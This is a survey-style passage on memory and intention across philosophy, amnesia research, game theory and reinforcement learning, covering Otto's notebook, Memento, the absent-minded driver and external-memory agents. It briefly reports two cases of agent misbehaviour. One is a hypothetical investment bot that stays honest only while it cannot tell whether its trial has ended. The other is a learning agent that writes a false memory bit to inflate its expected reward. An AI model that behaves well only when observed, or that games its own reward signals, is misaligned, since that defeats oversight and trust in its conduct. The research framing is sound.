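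Brian Hedden has a different reason for denying that past decisions bind. On his view, called time-slice rationality, what it is rational for someone to do now depends only on her present state of mind, and her past decisions matter to her in the same way that other people's would. Nefsky and Tenenbaum object that if her earlier self were like another person, it could persuade, tempt or force her, but it could not form an intention for her to act on. Hedden's view is about what rationality requires, however, so he can accept that people keep intentions for years and benefit from doing so.

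Ferrero comes close to Hedden's position, but he thinks someone is irrational if she arbitrarily discards an attitude she has retained, without suspecting that she has misremembered it or was in a poor position to form it. A person who habitually did this could never build on anything she had learned.

### A costly task due by Friday

The philosopher and psychiatrist Chandra Sripada most directly challenges the role of stored intentions. His view, which he calls valuationism, is that people act on estimates of value that they consult at each choice, and that intentions explain little. He bases it on reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from reward which actions to take. In *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, Sripada describes two components of such an agent: a reward function, which determines what the agent ultimately seeks, and a set of value representations,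 which predict the total reward that will follow each action.

Such an agent need not be short-sighted. Laying bricks today can have a high value because it leads to a house next year, and the agent may choose bricklaying again tomorrow for the same reason. It can continue long projects because the values of its options stay fairly stable. Memory matters in this account because it supplies information about the options and their values. Sripada also holds that a complex agent of this kind can plan and deliberate.

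*Memory, Reinforcement Learning, and Temporally Extended Agency*, a paper for a 2026 conference, tests this account with an everyday case. Someone must do an unpleasant task before Friday. She can put it off each day from Monday to Thursday, but the risk that something will prevent her from doing it grows as Friday approaches. The paper cites psychological studies in which people in this position were able to plan the task for early in the week and then do it.

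An example with invented numbers shows why this is hard to explain by present values alone. Suppose the task takes 4 points of effort on the day she does it, while effort she puts off feels half as bad. Missing the deadline would lose her 20 points. On Monday, waiting one more day adds a 5% chance of missing it. On Tuesday it adds 8%, and on Wednesday 15%.

| Day | Cost of doing it now | Cost of waiting until tomorrow | Choice by present value |
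|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 4 | 2 + 1 = 3 | Wait |
| Tuesday | 4 | 2 + 1.6 = 3.6 | Wait |
| Wednesday | 4 | 2 + 3 = 5 | Do it |

On Monday, a person might prefer to do a task on Tuesday rather than Wednesday, because the effort feels equally distant either way and Tuesday is safer. When Tuesday comes, waiting looks better. If present values decide, she does the task on Wednesday, even if she had planned it for Tuesday. Many people would sometimes do it on Tuesday as planned, and an account of their agency should explain how.

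A supporter of reinforcement learning might say that people's actions reveal their true preferences, but this view leaves no difference between resisting a temptation and never having had one. It fits any behaviour, because if someone did a task on Tuesday, the supporter can conclude that it wasn't so burdensome after all.

A better explanation is that she learns that postponing tends to turn out badly and adopts a general policy of doing unpleasant tasks early. This probably describes many people. However, she still has to follow the policy on Tuesday, when waiting looks better. If she follows it because she does not weigh it against the attractions of waiting, it functions much like an intention. If she follows it because she places a high value on doing so, then doing the task on Tuesday was her best option anyway, as on the revealed-preference account. Sripada may be content with this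 second answer. *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making* (Sripada, 2026) distinguishes a level at which values select among options from a "meta-level", and general policies might compete at the meta-level.

The remaining proposal uses successor representations, which are stored predictions of the situations that tend to follow the present one. By simulating the task in advance, she might join its steps into a single unit. That could explain why she finishes the task once she has started, but her difficulty on Tuesday is starting it.

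*Memory, Reinforcement Learning, and Temporally Extended Agency* rejects all three explanations because they limit memory to recording facts and past experiences. It argues that memory must also retain the intended action and the agent's commitment to it. This fits Richard Holton's account of resolutions, which are intentions that people form partly to withstand inclinations they expect to have later. If she resolves on Monday to do the task on Tuesday, she already expects to feel on Tuesday that it can wait until Wednesday. That feeling is no reason to reconsider, because she made the resolution to overcome it.

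The Friday case counts strongly against an account on which only the effort and the risk matter on Tuesday, but less strongly against one that also counts the loss from breaking a decision, as Paul does. If breaking Monday's decision added even half a point in lost confidence, the total loss from waiting on Tuesday would be 4.1 points, and she would do the task. She would have to remember on Tuesday that she had decided, but only as a fact about herself. She would act the same way whether she had kept the commitment or merely remembered making it, so the fact that people do such tasks early does not show whether they keep their commitments or only remember them.

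Another paper for the same conference, *Beyond Deliberation*, proposes combining the two views. It keeps the filter from Bratman's theory, because a filter based only on value could not exclude an option that the agent would value highly. But it also argues that an intention can change in memory while the agent isn't thinking about it. Someone who decides on a career may find months later that it no longer motivates her, although she has never reconsidered it and has learned nothing decisive. Replaying past experiences may have lowered the career's value for her, or its emotional associations may have changed. Her intention may also have become more abstract, shifting from a particular job to a kind of career, so that she would now consider a similar job elsewhere that she had once ruled out. If this is right, an intention may differ somewhat from the one the agent formed, even if she has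 kept it.

### Choices about the future in severe amnesia

Researchers can test how much of this depends on memory for one's own life by studying people with severe amnesia. After a motorcycle accident damaged his hippocampus and nearby regions on both sides of the brain, a man known as K.C. could not remember any experience from his past or imagine one in his future. When the psychologist Endel Tulving asked him what he would be doing the next day, he paused for 15 seconds and replied that he didn't know. He described his state of mind as "blank".

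In *Individuals with episodic amnesia are not stuck in time*, Craver, Kwan and colleagues (2014) argue, mainly from tests of K.C., against some researchers' conclusion that people like him are trapped in the present. He knew that the past cannot change and that the future can, and he kept factual knowledge of his life before the accident. He placed 10 of 15 events from that life in the right order on a timeline, and four of the five he misplaced were events he didn't know about. On a questionnaire about attitudes to time, he scored in the first percentile for living for present pleasure and only slightly higher for present fatalism. His highest scores were for a positive view of his past and for orientation towards the future.

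Questionnaires show only what a person says about the future, so the researchers also gave him choices between smaller rewards now and larger ones later. These choices measure delay discounting, the tendency to value a reward less the longer one must wait for it. A common formula for the present value of a reward is

$$V = \frac{A}{1 + kD}$$

where $A$ is the amount, $D$ the delay and $k$ the rate at which the person discounts. At $k = 0.5$ per year, $100 in two years is worth $50 now. If K.C. were stuck in the present, he should discount very steeply. If he ignored time altogether, he should always take the larger sum. In fact, he discounted rewards of $100 and $2,000 over delays of up to ten years much as about 18 healthy people did. Kwan, Craver and colleagues (2011), in *Future decision-making without episodic mental time travel*, had already reported that his discounting was within the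 normal range. Three other people with amnesia, known as D.G., D.A. and H.C., also made such choices much as healthy people do.

Craver, Cova and colleagues tested K.C. for the Allais paradox in *An Allais paradox without mental time travel*. Many people prefer a certain $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000, but prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000, although the second pair is the first with both chances divided by four. One explanation is that they anticipate how much they would regret giving up a sure thing. K.C. could say what regret was, but could not name any regret of his own. If the effect depended on imagining one's own future regret, he should not have shown it, but he showed it as much as healthy people did.

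Imagining the future may still influence such choices. *Gender-Specific Differences in the Relationship between Autobiographical Memory and Intertemporal Choice* describes an experiment in which healthy people discounted less when researchers prompted them to imagine spending a future reward, while people with hippocampal amnesia did not. Memory loss may also make people value the future less. According to *Subjective Time in Dementia*, patients with Alzheimer's disease or mild cognitive impairment discount more steeply the more trouble they have remembering their past and imagining their future. These conditions can affect more than memory, however, so memory loss may not be the cause. Rats also discount more steeply after hippocampal damage, as *A framework for uniting space and time in the mind and brain* notes, but a rat has to learn the delays by experience, whereas an experimenter can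 tell a person about them.

People with amnesia do much worse when a choice depends on what happened before. In the Iowa Gambling Task, a player draws cards from several decks and has to learn from wins and losses which decks pay best in the long run. *No evidence of risk-taking or impulsive behaviour*, by Rosenbaum, Kwan and colleagues, cites findings that people with hippocampal damage form no clear preference for the better decks even after many trials. K.C., the person with amnesia studied in that paper, was neither impulsive nor inclined to take risks, so poor results on the card task need not mean that a player cares less about the future. The player may have forgotten the earlier draws. The discounting tasks did not require K.C. to remember earlier trials, because he had both amounts and the delay in front of him. He was finished as soon as he answered and never had to act on a choice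 days after making it.

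## Whether a written note can carry an intention

K.C. would have forgotten making a choice by the time he needed to act on it a week later, but he could have written it down. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether writing can do what memory does. They have mostly discussed notes about facts, and a note about a decision may be a harder case.

### Otto's notebook

In *The extended mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) imagine two people who want to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga recalls that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease, so he carries a notebook everywhere and writes down what he learns. He looks up the address in his notebook and walks to 53rd Street. Inga clearly believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she thought about it. Clark and Chalmers claim that Otto also believed it before he opened the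 notebook.

Clark and Chalmers hold that information counts as a belief because of how it guides a person's thought and action, wherever it is kept. They imagine a Twin Otto, who is identical to Otto from the skin inwards but once wrote "51st Street" in his notebook by mistake, so he walks to 51st Street. They conclude that the two men have different beliefs.

They don't want every book on a person's shelves to count as part of her mind, so they pick out four features of Otto's notebook:

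1. He rarely acts without consulting it when its contents would be relevant.
2. He can get at the information without difficulty.
3. He automatically accepts what he reads there.
4. He wrote the information down because he had consciously accepted it.

They are unsure whether a belief needs the fourth feature, since people might acquire some beliefs subliminally.

The usual objection, which Clark calls the "Otto 2-step" in *Memento's Revenge*, is that Otto at first believes only that the address is in his notebook, which leads him to look there and form a new belief about the street. Clark and Chalmers reply that one could also describe Inga as believing that her memory holds the address, consulting it, and then forming a belief about the street. Nobody does, because Inga uses her memory without thinking about it. Otto is just as used to his notebook, so the extra belief explains nothing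 in his case either.

Gertler, in *The Narrow Mind*, objects that the notebook influences Otto only through what he consciously believes after reading it. If Twin Otto, whose notebook wrongly puts the museum on 51st Street, misread "51st" as "53rd", he would walk to the right street. Gertler accepts that the notebook is as much a part of Otto's mind as his stored beliefs are, but she concludes that stored beliefs aren't strictly part of anyone's mind either. Only "occurrent" states, those active at the moment, are. The dispute is mainly about where the mind ends, since both sides agree that Otto gets to the museum by using the notebook.

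### Why an intention is a harder case

In the original story, Otto decides to visit the museum on the day he goes. He looks up the address in the notebook, but he never has to recover the decision from it. Clark and Chalmers barely discuss whether attitudes other than belief could be outside the head, though they suggest that a waiter who knows someone's favourite meals might be a case of extended desire.

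Suppose instead that Otto decides on Monday to go to the museum on Thursday, and writes "Museum on Thursday". He can find this entry as easily as the address and consult it as regularly. But the condition of automatic acceptance causes trouble. To accept an address is to believe it, but Otto could accept that he decided to go and still not be committed to going, like the woman reading her own note about the form.

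Intentions also expire when someone acts on them. After Otto visits the museum, the address on 53rd Street is still correct, but he could read the entry about Thursday and go again.

Another of Gertler's examples shows that a decision, unlike an address, belongs to someone. Otto shares a notebook with his twin brother Ingo, who also has Alzheimer's disease. Each trusts the other's entries as much as his own, and they can't tell who wrote what. Gertler finds it troubling that their minds would then overlap. Sharing addresses causes no practical difficulty, because the museum is in the same place for both brothers. But if the entry is "Post the form on Thursday", both might try to post it, or each might leave it to the other.

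### Grünbaum's argument

Grünbaum, in *Memory and Commitment to Do*, argues that written records cannot keep an intention by themselves. His example is Leonard Shelby, the main character of Christopher Nolan's film *Memento* (2000). An attack left Leonard unable to form lasting new memories, and he believes that the attacker also raped and murdered his wife. He hunts for the man with the help of notes, photographs and tattoos, but forgets what he has learned within minutes. Grünbaum's argument goes roughly as follows:

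1. People often resume an interrupted task, or start one they planned earlier, without deciding again whether to do it.
2. To do this, they must retain their commitment to the act as well as a description of it. Someone who recalled only the description would still have to decide whether to act on it.
3. A note contains only a message, such as a report or an order.
4. Its reader has to interpret the message and then decide what to do about it.
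5. Someone who did this with every plan would be constantly reconsidering, and her plans would lose their stability.
6. So notes alone cannot keep an intention.

Leonard has severe difficulty interpreting his notes. If he finds the message "Find him and kill him", he cannot tell whether it expresses an intention he has yet to carry out, one he has already carried out, or an order for someone else. He also has to work out who "him" is.

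This argument doesn't depend on the notes being on paper. Grünbaum imagines an "internalist Shelby", whose brain stores the same messages but who has no special memory for commitments. This Shelby would have to interpret the messages and decide what to do in just the same way. So Grünbaum could agree with Clark and Chalmers that location doesn't matter, and even that Otto's notebook contains his beliefs, while denying that it contains his intentions.

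Grünbaum's alternative, which he calls the state-transition account, is that a commitment stays in long-term memory as a standing state and becomes active again when the person needs it. Someone who goes back to a half-built wardrobe after lunch is still committed to building it, and remembering makes that commitment active without her first having to learn that she had it. Inga's belief about the museum works similarly, since she can recall the address without thinking about her own beliefs. In this short essay, Grünbaum says more about what a memory for commitments would have to do than about how it would work.

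### A habit of following one's notes

Grünbaum's reader first learns that she decided something and then decides whether to do it, which looks very like the Otto 2-step. Clark and Chalmers could reply that a practised diary user skips the second decision. Suppose the woman with the form habitually does whatever her diary lists for the day. On Thursday she reads "Post the form" and picks up the envelope without reconsidering whether to post it.

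Bratman's account supports this reply, because on that account even a perfectly remembered intention depends largely on habit for its stability. A habit of following one's notes might provide the same stability.

Grünbaum could answer that a policy of following notes is a commitment, which the reader has to retain. The reader can't solve this by writing "Always follow your notes" on the first page, because she would need a further policy of following that note. So notes alone aren't enough. But the reader doesn't need a policy if she has a habit of following them, and people can have habits without remembering deciding to adopt them. Hopkins, in *‘Remember Leonard Shelby.’ Memento and the double life of memory*, points out that Leonard can still form new habits. He has learned to search his pockets for photographs whenever he wants to know if he has met someone before.

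Habits help less with interpreting notes, though a careful writer can make it easier. If every entry has a date, a full name instead of "him", and a box to tick when the task is done, the reader has little left to interpret. Leonard's notes are hard to use partly because they are so short.

Even with good notes and a habit of checking them, the reader differs from someone who has kept the intention in mind. Grünbaum notes that remembering a commitment also helps a person plan other actions that might conflict with it. If a friend proposes a day trip, a woman who remembers that she means to be at the postbox on Thursday can rule out that day. If the intention is only in her diary, she may agree to Thursday and find the clash when she reads the entry. She could avoid this by checking the diary before accepting, as many people do, but she would have to check it whenever she made a plan, as well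 as on the day of the task.

A note and a suitable habit can together lead someone to act without deciding again. It is harder to say whether she has kept the intention she formed on Monday or formed a new one just like it when she read the note. If the habit also made her check her diary before making other plans, the two descriptions would predict nearly the same behaviour.

### The authority of a past decision

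A habit of obeying notes could also lead someone to do things she has no good reason to do. Ferrero (2010), in *Decisions, Diachronic Autonomy & the Division of Deliberative Labor*, asks how a past decision can properly influence a person who is free to change her mind. He thinks the decision must make a difference when the time comes to act, but without manipulating her, so that she is "guided, not goaded" by it.

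On some accounts, she keeps to a decision because she wants to protect her reputation for steadfastness or avoid undoing arrangements she has already made. Ferrero objects that these considerations have nothing to do with the original reasons for posting the form, much as Nefsky and Tenenbaum object to Paul's account. He adds that such considerations would give her a reason to post it even if she would now decide against it on the merits.

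Other philosophers treat a decision as a way of choosing between equally good options, as when someone picks one of two identical postboxes. This involves no manipulation, but because the choice was arbitrary, Ferrero doubts that it gives the person much reason not to choose again later. The account also doesn't fit most decisions, which aren't between equally good options.

John Broome proposes that rationality requires people to carry out a decision unless they repudiate it, and says that intentions usually persist until people act on them. Ferrero thinks this makes a decision too automatic, because the agent has to use her judgement on Thursday only if she wants to stop. The students' scheduled emails were an extreme example, because once a student had set the time, the email went out whether or not she still approved.

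Ferrero's answer is the division of deliberative labour, in which Monday's decision gives her a reason not to reopen the question on Thursday. He treats this as an exclusionary reason, Joseph Raz's term for a reason to set certain other reasons aside. She is justified in acting on it only if she has grounds to believe she would reach the same conclusion if she considered the question again.

A note that gives the reason for the decision can help her meet this condition, because she can check whether the reason still holds. She may be in a better position than someone who remembers deciding to post the form but has forgotten why. A note that reads only "Post the form" gives her far less evidence, though she has some if she knows that she usually writes sensible notes.

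Ferrero's account narrows the gap between memory and writing, because it holds that someone who remembers her decision needs grounds for relying on it, just as the reader of a note does. The reader doesn't have to go through the evidence every time, as long as she notices when something is obviously wrong, such as a note in unfamiliar handwriting or one telling her to post a form that is already in the postbox. Her habit of relying on notes therefore needs exceptions, like the override in Bratman's filter.

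### Whether memory is a message from a former self

If memory were only a message from a former self, everyone would be in the position of Grünbaum's internalist Shelby. Someone who remembered deciding on Monday to post a form would be receiving testimony from her Monday self, and would have to judge whether to trust it. The philosopher David Barnett calls a view of this kind about belief the "diary model" and rejects it. He argues that memory and a diary play different psychological roles, and that this difference affects what a person is justified in believing.

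Popple (2026), in *The Write Kind of Memory*, notes that people recall things with varying degrees of confidence, and that remembering can change what they remember. In Otto's notebook, by contrast, what he ate for lunch five years ago looks as certain as the museum's address. Popple is discussing beliefs, but the same seems true of decisions. Someone may remember that she was only half-serious about repainting the kitchen, but her note "Repaint kitchen" looks the same however serious she was.

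A written record can also help because it doesn't change. In the example from *Beyond Deliberation*, a career plan lost its appeal over several months although the agent never reconsidered it. Rereading a note made at the start would not restore the appeal, but she would see that something had changed and could ask whether she had a good reason for the change.

Hinchman (2017), in *What on Earth Was I Thinking*, explains the stability of intentions by a kind of trust in one's earlier self. To stick to a plan, a person must keep feeling that the self who made it speaks for her until the plan is complete. Someone reading her own diary could have this trust if the writing still seemed to express her view. It would be harder for Leonard, who has no idea what he was thinking when he wrote most of his notes.

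*Narrative and the Stability of Intention* (2017) compares intending to telling a story in which the self who will act is a character and a still later self is the listener. If this is right, a written order to whoever reads it on Thursday leaves out part of an intention, because that reader also has to see her act as part of something she will later look back on.

### How Leonard's system fails

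Grünbaum uses Leonard to show how an agent without memory for commitments would have to keep reconsidering. In the film, though, Leonard rarely reconsiders his main project. Paul Smart observes in *Extended Memory, the Extended Mind, and the Nature of Technology-Mediated Memory Enhancement* that Leonard carries his records everywhere, consults them in most situations and trusts them, much as Otto does. Smart traces Leonard's downfall to this trust.

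In Hopkins's account, a man called Teddy claims that Leonard has already killed the real attacker, and admits that he has since been using Leonard to kill criminals. Leonard is furious. He writes down Teddy's licence number as the attacker's, knowing that this is false, and burns two photographs, one of himself rejoicing over the attacker's death and one of the body of a man he has just killed. He soon forgets doing this, has the number tattooed on his body as a fact, and eventually kills Teddy.

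Leonard burned the first photograph, his record that the task was complete, so he could go on pursuing a revenge that he may already have had. The false number also shows that an agent can bring about what it earlier intended without carrying out that intention. Leonard wanted Teddy dead when he wrote the number down, but when he kills Teddy, he doesn't know about that decision and thinks he is avenging his wife. In Ferrero's terms, Leonard's past self has goaded him into the killing.

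Leonard's persistence in *Memento* is only weak evidence that notes can keep a commitment. He still remembers the attack, and Hopkins argues that his grief dominates him because he can't form memories of later events that might put it in perspective. His desire for revenge may start again each time he remembers his wife. If so, his motive comes from his own memory, and he uses the notes mainly to identify a target. Leonard is also fictional, so the film can't show how people with real memory loss use notebooks.

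Hopkins warns that ordinary memory isn't safe from this kind of tampering either. Leonard in effect chooses to remember something false when he writes the number down. People can't do that with ordinary memory, but they can repeat a comforting story until they take it for a memory. Teddy suggests that Leonard has also done this with his own past.

### What the agent has to supply

Even with an excellent notebook, an agent has to do some things for itself. None of these philosophers gives the following list, which is an inference from their arguments. An agent that keeps its intentions in writing must be able to:

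1. hold an intention long enough to write it down;
2. consult the record when it is relevant;
3. give the record weight, by treating it as a reason to act or simply by acting on it;
4. hold the recovered intention long enough to carry it out.

Leonard fails at the first in a scene that Hopkins calls darkly comic. He finds out that a woman named Natalie means to use him, but she has hidden all the pens, and he forgets before he can write it down. Another person could have written it down for him, but he would still have had to remember it until he told them. A habit of writing things down at once would shorten the time he has to remember them, but not eliminate it.

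Help with consulting a record is easier to get. Leonard's habit of searching his pockets provides some of it, and a friend could hand him the right photograph. He and the friend would need to remember only when to look, not the particular intention.

Someone may also give weight to a record out of habit, but she is easier to deceive if she never checks what she reads. A friend might vouch for a note, but then she would have to trust the friend, and Leonard's experience with Teddy shows how badly this can go. However many people help, she must at some point act on something without asking for further support.

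How long someone must remember an intention after reading it in a note depends partly on how the task is divided. A woman with only a few minutes' memory could post a form if the postbox were close by. She could build a wardrobe by reading one instruction at a time and looking at the half-built frame to see where she had got to. She would still need to remember each instruction while she followed it, and something would have to bring her back to the page for the next one.

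A helper could do that too, by standing next to her and reading each instruction aloud. But the more the helper decides, the less clear it is whose intention they are carrying out. If the helper kept the diary, chose the day and directed every step, the wardrobe would still get built, but the woman might be like the mason who put each stone where the foreman pointed.

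## How much internal memory an external record can replace

Someone building a wardrobe from written instructions has to remember each instruction only while following it. Game theorists and computer scientists study much simpler agents, for which they can calculate how much memory a mark outside the agent saves. They assume the agent is willing to follow its records, so their results concern only the information in the records.

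### The absent-minded driver

Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, describe a man in a bar planning his drive home. To get home, he has to take the second highway exit, which has a payoff of 4. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, where he gets 0. If he passes both, he spends the night at a motel and gets 1. The two junctions look alike, and when he reaches one he can't remember whether he has already passed the other. Piccione and Rubinstein use the term "absentmindedness" for this inability to tell apart two situations that occur one after the other on the same trip.

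He can't plan to continue at the first junction and exit at the second, because he would have to know which one he was at. If he always exits he gets 0, and if he always continues he gets 1. He does better by leaving the choice to chance. If he continues with probability $p$ at each junction, he gets home with probability $p(1-p)$ and ends up at the motel with probability $p^2$, so his expected payoff is

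$$4p(1-p) + p^2 = 4p - 3p^2$$

If the driver tosses a coin at each junction, his expected payoff is 1.25. His best strategy is to drive on with probability $p = 2/3$ at each junction, which raises his expected payoff to 4/3 but gets him home on only two trips in nine.

The example drew the most attention for a puzzle about sticking to plans. Suppose the driver can't randomise, so he plans at the bar to continue at every junction. When he reaches a junction, he reasons that it is equally likely to be the first or the second, so exiting would give him an expected payoff of 2 instead of 1. He now wants to change his plan, even though he has learned nothing he didn't foresee at the bar. But if he is a driver who exits at junctions, he would have exited at the first one, so he must be at the first junction now, where exiting gives him a payoff of 0.

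Aumann, Hart and Perry, in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, deny there is a paradox. They argue that at one junction the driver can decide only what to do there, which resembles Ferrero's temporal locality. If he takes his behaviour at the other junction as given, he has no reason to depart from the plan of exiting with probability 1/3. Piccione and Rubinstein reply in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997) that this reading is plausible but not the only one. The driver might instead think that whatever he decides now, he would also decide at the other junction. Then the only plan he would not want to change is exiting with probability 5/9, which is worth just 1.19 when he considers it at the bar.

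Piccione and Rubinstein exclude external devices that would help the driver keep track. With one, he could avoid gambling. For example, he could put a sticker on the dashboard whenever he drove past a junction, and follow the rule "exit if there is a sticker, otherwise continue". He would then get the full 4 without recalling the first junction. This would also resolve the dispute about his plan, because he would know which junction he was at.

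Berker, Tewolde and colleagues (2024), in *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games*, divide what an agent gets with perfect recall by what it gets without it. For the driver the ratio is 3, but it can be far larger. In one example, a player called Lenny has to choose left in the first half of a series of rounds and right in the second half, but his memory resets after every round. With perfect recall he would always succeed. Without it, his best strategy is to toss a coin each round, which over ten rounds works once in 1,024 attempts on average.

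In other tasks, recall has no benefit. Berker and colleagues prove this for an agent that acts alone, faces no chance events and is never absent-minded. Such an agent can decide every step in advance. The proof assumes that the agent remembers its plan, as the driver remembers his rule about the sticker. Piccione and Rubinstein mention that new models are needed for agents that only partly recall their own strategy.

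Recall can even do harm when other people know about it. Berker and colleagues imagine an investment bot that offers Alice a free trial and then manages her money. If the bot can't tell whether the trial is over, Alice can trust it, because the risk of being caught cheating during the trial gives it a reason to behave honestly throughout. If it knows when the trial ends, it will behave until then and take the money afterwards. Alice foresees this and declines the offer, which leaves both worse off. A written record of when the trial ended would do the same harm as a better memory.

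### What an unreliable mark is worth

Stickers fall off, and old ones get left behind. Piccione and Rubinstein do not analyse such marks, so this calculation is this reference's own. Let $r$ be the probability that the driver's mark is still visible at the second junction. If it is, he exits and gets 4. If it isn't, he drives on to the motel and gets 1. His expected payoff is $4r + (1-r) = 1 + 3r$.

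Now let $f$ be the probability that a stray mark is on the dashboard when he reaches the first junction, perhaps because he forgot to remove yesterday's sticker. He then exits immediately and gets 0, so his expected payoff falls to $(1-f)(1+3r)$. Trusting marks beats having none when

$$(1-f)(1+3r) > \tfrac{4}{3}$$

| Chance that his mark survives ($r$) | Chance of a stray mark ($f$) | Expected payoff | Better than no marks? |
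|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4 | Yes |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 3.33 | Yes |
| 0.5 | 0 | 2.5 | Yes |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.25 | No |
| 0.1 | 0 | 1.3 | No |
| 1 | 0.7 | 1.2 | No |

If there are no stray marks, the driver's own mark is worth trusting as long as it survives more than one time in nine. If it always survives, it is worth trusting as long as stray marks appear on fewer than two trips in three. Marks this unreliable are worth trusting only because he does so badly without them. A driver whose memory alone earned him 3.5 on average would need a mark that survived more than five times in six, even with no stray marks.

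When marks are nearly perfect, stray marks do slightly more harm than lost ones. Each extra percentage point of stray marks reduces his expected payoff by 0.04, compared with 0.03 for lost marks, because a stray mark sends him to the disastrous area and a lost one only to the motel. With other payoffs, the order could reverse.

This calculation understates the value of fragile marks because the driver follows his rule rigidly. If his stickers usually fall off, he should sometimes exit without seeing one. Suppose there are no stray marks and he continues past an unmarked junction with probability $q$. His expected payoff is $4q - 3(1-r)q^2$. When $r$ is below 1/3, his best choice is $q = 2/(3(1-r))$, which gives him $4/(3(1-r))$. With a mark that survives one time in ten, he can expect 1.48, which is more than the 1.3 he gets from the rigid rule and more than he could get with no mark. So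 without stray marks, even a very fragile mark helps a driver who knows how fragile it is.

### Learning what to write

A sticker is either there or not, so it stores one bit. With $k$ bits, an agent can distinguish $2^k$ situations. For ten rounds, Lenny would need three bits, because he has to know how many times he has gone left, from zero to five.

The driver worked out his rule at the bar, but Peshkin, Meuleau and Kaelbling (1999), in *Learning Policies with External Memory*, asked whether an agent could learn such a rule by trial and error. Their reinforcement-learning agents cannot remember earlier observations and respond only to what they observe now. However, they can observe and change some external bits. Peshkin and colleagues compare this to leaving a book by the door to remember to take it to work.

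In one task, a cart has to drive from an unloading point to a loading point and back along a row of five locations. It can't observe whether it is loaded, so each place in between looks the same in both directions. One bit of memory is enough. The cart can set the bit at the unloading point and drive right while it is set, then clear it at the loading point and drive left. Peshkin and colleagues had the cart learn this rule by itself, using two algorithms called SARSA and VAPS. They averaged the results over 50 runs of 1,000 trials each. In most runs the cart learned to make the trip in the minimum 9 steps, though occasionally its performance then got worse again.

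A later version of the task added a second loading point, where the cart was punished for picking up a load. VAPS still came close to the best solution, but SARSA didn't. After a failed trip, SARSA penalised every action along the way equally, whereas VAPS penalised the choice that caused the failure more heavily.

Giving an agent more bits can make learning harder. If the agent can rewrite all its bits at every step, each extra bit doubles the number of actions it has to try. *The act of remembering* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) points out that an agent can also write things that are false. In the paper's example, an agent has to reach a cookie while an invisible force pulls it downwards, so nine out of ten attempts to move up fail. Pressing a button turns the force off. One bit could record whether the agent has pressed the button, but neither of the two algorithms tested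 learned to use the bit consistently.

Learning was unstable because the agent expected much more reward when the bit read "off" than when it read "on". It could therefore raise its expected reward by writing "off" before it had pressed the button. Leonard in *Memento* also wrote something false that misled his later self, though he did so knowingly.

Toro Icarte and colleagues replaced the bit with a record that could hold only real observations, and the agent chose when to save its current one. The agent did better on the cookie task with this record than with the bit. Peshkin and colleagues had managed with an ordinary bit, perhaps because their algorithms evaluated each action by the reward the agent actually received by the end of the trial. A false entry raises an agent's estimate of its reward without raising the reward itself. But the two tasks were different, so this may not be the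 whole explanation.

Deciding what an agent should record may be hard even for a designer who understands the task completely. Berker and colleagues prove that when an agent can't remember everything, choosing the most useful things to remember is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every such problem quickly.

### How much memory has to stay inside

One bit was enough for the cart because its task was small. In *Tight bounds for undirected graph exploration with pebbles and multiple agents*, Disser, Hackfeld and Klimm (2018) study an agent that has to visit every junction in a maze with $n$ junctions that all look alike. Without a way to mark junctions, the agent needs an internal memory that grows in proportion to $\log n$. If it has pebbles that it can tell apart, drop at a junction and pick up again, a fixed amount of internal memory is enough for a maze of any size, as long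 as the number of pebbles grows in proportion to $\log \log n$.

In a maze with 65,536 junctions, $\log n$ (to base 2) is 16 and $\log \log n$ is 4. In a maze with about 4.3 billion junctions, $\log n$ doubles to 32, while $\log \log n$ rises only to 5. The result leaves out constant factors, so these figures show how fast the requirements grow, not how many bits or pebbles are needed.

The agent first explores as many junctions as its small memory allows. It then stores information in the positions of its pebbles along the route it has found. This extra memory lets it explore a longer route, which can hold more information, and it repeats the process until it has covered the maze. The agent needs less internal memory this way but takes more time, because it has to walk to the right place on the route to read or change what it has stored.

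The agent always needs a fixed amount of internal memory to run its procedure and keep track of the current step. A moderate amount of additional memory doesn't reduce the number of pebbles it needs by much. An agent with memory well below $\log n$ needs a number of pebbles proportional to $\log \log n$, and with that many pebbles it could manage with hardly any memory.

Disser and colleagues also replaced the pebbles with helpers that could move around and each had a small fixed memory. The number of helpers required still grew in proportion to $\log \log n$, so for this task they are not much better than pebbles.

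### Artifacts and the folded page

An agent can also learn about its past from marks it left unintentionally, such as footprints in snow. *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary* (Martin, Mince and colleagues, 2026) defines an artifact as an observation $o$ that guarantees the agent made a different observation $o'$ earlier. In the paper's example, Alice folds the corner of a page when she stops reading and unfolds it when she starts again. When she sees a folded page, she therefore knows that she has already seen it unfolded.

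The driver's sticker is an artifact if it can appear only after he has passed a junction. It still counts if it sometimes falls off, because the definition requires only that when he sees the sticker, he must have passed the junction. If stickers sometimes appeared without his having passed a junction, the sticker would not be an artifact, although the calculation above shows that it could still be very useful. Martin and colleagues acknowledge that their definition requires certainty, and they leave partial information for later work.

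Their main theorem holds that an agent can forget whatever an artifact already tells it. Let $H$ be a history that includes an artifact, and let $X$ be whatever the agent observes next. The theorem says that the agent can drop one earlier observation from $H$ and be left with a shorter history $H'$ for which

$$I(X; H) = I(X; H')$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The shorter history is therefore just as good for predicting what comes next. To prove this, Martin and colleagues remove the earlier observation, here called $Y$, and split the information in $H$ into two parts:

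$$I(X; H) = I(X; H') + I(X; Y \mid H')$$

The second part, what $Y$ adds for someone who already knows $H'$, is zero because the artifact is still in $H'$ and reveals $Y$.

The definition requires an artifact to show only that the earlier observation occurred, but the proof also requires it to show *when*. If Alice can't tell from the fold whether she folded the page yesterday or last month, she could lose something by forgetting. She also has to remember what a folded page means, but she needs to learn this only once for all her books.

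### Whether a visible path is memory or guidance

Martin and colleagues then tested whether artifacts let smaller agents perform as well as larger ones. Their agents learned to find a goal on a 13-by-13 grid, where each cell had its own faint pattern of black and white dots. An agent saw only the area around it. Each time it reached the goal, it earned one point and returned to the start. In different versions, the experimenters marked the grid with the shortest path to the goal, a path 8 steps longer, a misleading path that veered away from the goal, a random path or a set of geometric landmarks.

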